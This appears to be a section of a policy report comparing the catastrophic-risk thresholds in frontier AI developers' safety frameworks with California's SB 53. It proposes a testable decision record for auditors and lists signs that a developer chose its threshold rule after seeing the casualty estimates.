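### What published frameworks compare with a threshold

Most frameworks use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Frameworks define these thresholds differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one framework with qualitative thresholds, which state how a system could help people cause severe harm. Another uses three levels based on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

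"Uniquely enable" is a much stricter causal test than the statute's "materially contribute", because a model could make scenario A's incident far easier without being the only way to carry it out. That framework's middle level partly compensates by barring the release of a model that provides significant uplift but can't uniquely enable a catastrophe. Even so, a developer that assessed only unique enablement could exclude scenario A before considering its casualty estimate.

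According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind starts from scenarios, setting its Critical Capability Levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added wording for harmful manipulation that, like the cyber threshold, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a number for "severe". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, finds that the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

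OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both figures are far above the statutory threshold. Even if "thousands" means only 1,000, scenario A has about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching that number and scenario C about 3 percent. B and D have practically no chance, and scenario E's upper bound of $1.8 billion is less than a fiftieth of $100 billion. With a 1 percent trigger, an assessor would include only C under OpenAI's definition, but all five scenarios under the statutory threshold.

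Alongside that document, OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's act and the EU's code of practice. The framework acknowledges that the older document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Similarly, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces a document for SB 53 that sorts model capabilities into tiers, and keeps the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may differ from legal requirements. An auditor should check which definition the assessor used for each scenario, since a scenario could be too small for the voluntary policy and still belong in the legal framework.

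These companies' thresholds give little guidance on how to treat an uncertain casualty estimate. Anterola and colleagues quote the cyber and biological thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Only Google DeepMind's wording includes a statistic, expected harm, and none of the thresholds contains a percentile or a probability of exceeding a number of casualties. The companies have been more explicit about uncertainty over a model's capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as cautiously as ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Such decisions determine when safeguards start, but an assessor still has to choose how to treat an estimate that ranges from 2 to 200 casualties.

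### A record that an auditor can test

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an organisation following established risk management sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies and analyses particular risks. It then evaluates the results against those criteria. Testing laboratories follow the same order. UKAS expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule when they review the contract, and to add one if the technical standard doesn't contain one. SB 53 doesn't contain a decision rule either, so a developer applying it is in the same position as a laboratory whose standard lacks one.

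UKAS also rejects a claim that a method takes uncertainty into account, because the rule has to specify how. Publishing an uncertainty figure after the decision isn't enough either, since the figure played no part in the decision. A framework that promises to "consider the full range of outcomes" also doesn't specify how that range affects the decision. The record below, which covers scenario A under a 10 percent trigger and uses invented dates, would give an auditor something definite to check.

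| Entry | What the developer records | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Probability of more than 50 casualties, if the incident happens: 26% | Recalculates it from the median of 20 and the upper bound of 200 |
| Level | In scope at 10% or more | Checks that every scenario has the same level |
| Unit of incident | One attack, in any kind of place | Splits the scenario by place, merges it with similar ones, and notes any change |
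| Cost ratio | A wrong omission is 9 times as bad as a needless inclusion | Checks that 1 / (1 + 9) matches the level |
| Date fixed | January 15, 2027; first estimate on February 3 | Compares both dates with the files' version history |
| Evidence that would change the result | A median below about 8 with the same σ, or an upper bound below about 65 with the same median | Recalculates both figures and looks for such evidence |

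The developer should also record the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. For scenario A that range was 13 to 44 percent, all of it above the 10 percent trigger, so the result is the same for any probability in the range.

A developer should report the verdict with the probability and the rule behind it. UKAS gives the example of a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. The laboratory measures 495.2, which is above the minimum, but the probability that the true value is high enough is only 73 percent. Under a rule that requires 95 percent, the laboratory rejects the container and reports both percentages. Scenario A has a similar probability, 74 percent, of staying at or below 50 casualties. A developer could report it as "in scope, with a 26 percent chance of more than 50 casualties, against a trigger of 10 percent". Readers who prefer a different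 trigger can then see whether it would change the verdict.

The laws make it harder to change the rule quietly. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Switching from a 10 percent trigger to the median would probably count as a material modification, because it would remove A, C and E from the risks the framework must address. The developer can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer could therefore publish the rule in full and redact details of the scenarios.

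Illinois's audit rules suggest how long a developer should keep the decision record. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If the developer discarded the decision record sooner, nobody could check the auditor's conclusions about it.

An audit of this kind tests whether the developer followed its rule, not whether the rule is sound. If a framework adopted the lower bound, the auditor could confirm every calculation and still find none of the five scenarios in scope. The auditor should report that result alongside the finding on consistency, because a state attorney general could reasonably ask how the framework covers capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. Rerunning the scenarios under the other rules, as in the table that opens this section,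 takes a few minutes and shows how much the framework's scope depends on the developer's choice of rule.

### Signs that the estimate came before the rule

If the developer saw the estimates first, it could have picked whichever rule gave the answer it wanted. An auditor can look for these signs:

- **An odd trigger.** Few people would choose 27 percent for its own sake, but it excludes scenario A, at 26 percent.
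- **Exceptions to the statistic.** A developer says that it uses the mean, then caps the mean for A and switches to the median for C because the tail is unreliable. Only B is left, as under the median rule.
- **A late change to a bound.** After the first calculation, the assessor lowers scenario A's upper bound from 200 to 180, which takes its mean below 50.
- **New boundaries.** After the first results, the assessor merges incidents in crowded places with a much larger number in quiet ones.
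- **A cost ratio that doesn't fit.** The framework describes a wrong omission as 19 times as bad as a needless inclusion, which implies a trigger of 5 percent, but the assessor uses 20.
- **Evidence that works in one direction.** The record lists findings that would take A out of scope but none that would bring D in, such as an upper bound of 65 instead of 40.
- **Several near misses.** Three or four scenarios have means of 47, 48 or 49 casualties, and earlier drafts had them above 50.

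Any of these changes can have an innocent explanation. New data may justify an upper bound of 180, and an assessor may notice only after the first calculation that a scenario combines two kinds of incident. The auditor should check whether the evidence for a change predates it, and whether the developer applied the same reasoning to scenarios where it added risks to the framework.

If the history remains unclear, the auditor can apply the first version of the rule to the final estimates and the final version to the first estimates. Suppose scenario A is in scope under a 10 percent trigger and out of scope under a 27 percent trigger, whichever estimates are used. Then the change of trigger, rather than new evidence about the incident, removed scenario A from scope. The developer should have to justify that change without referring to scenario A.
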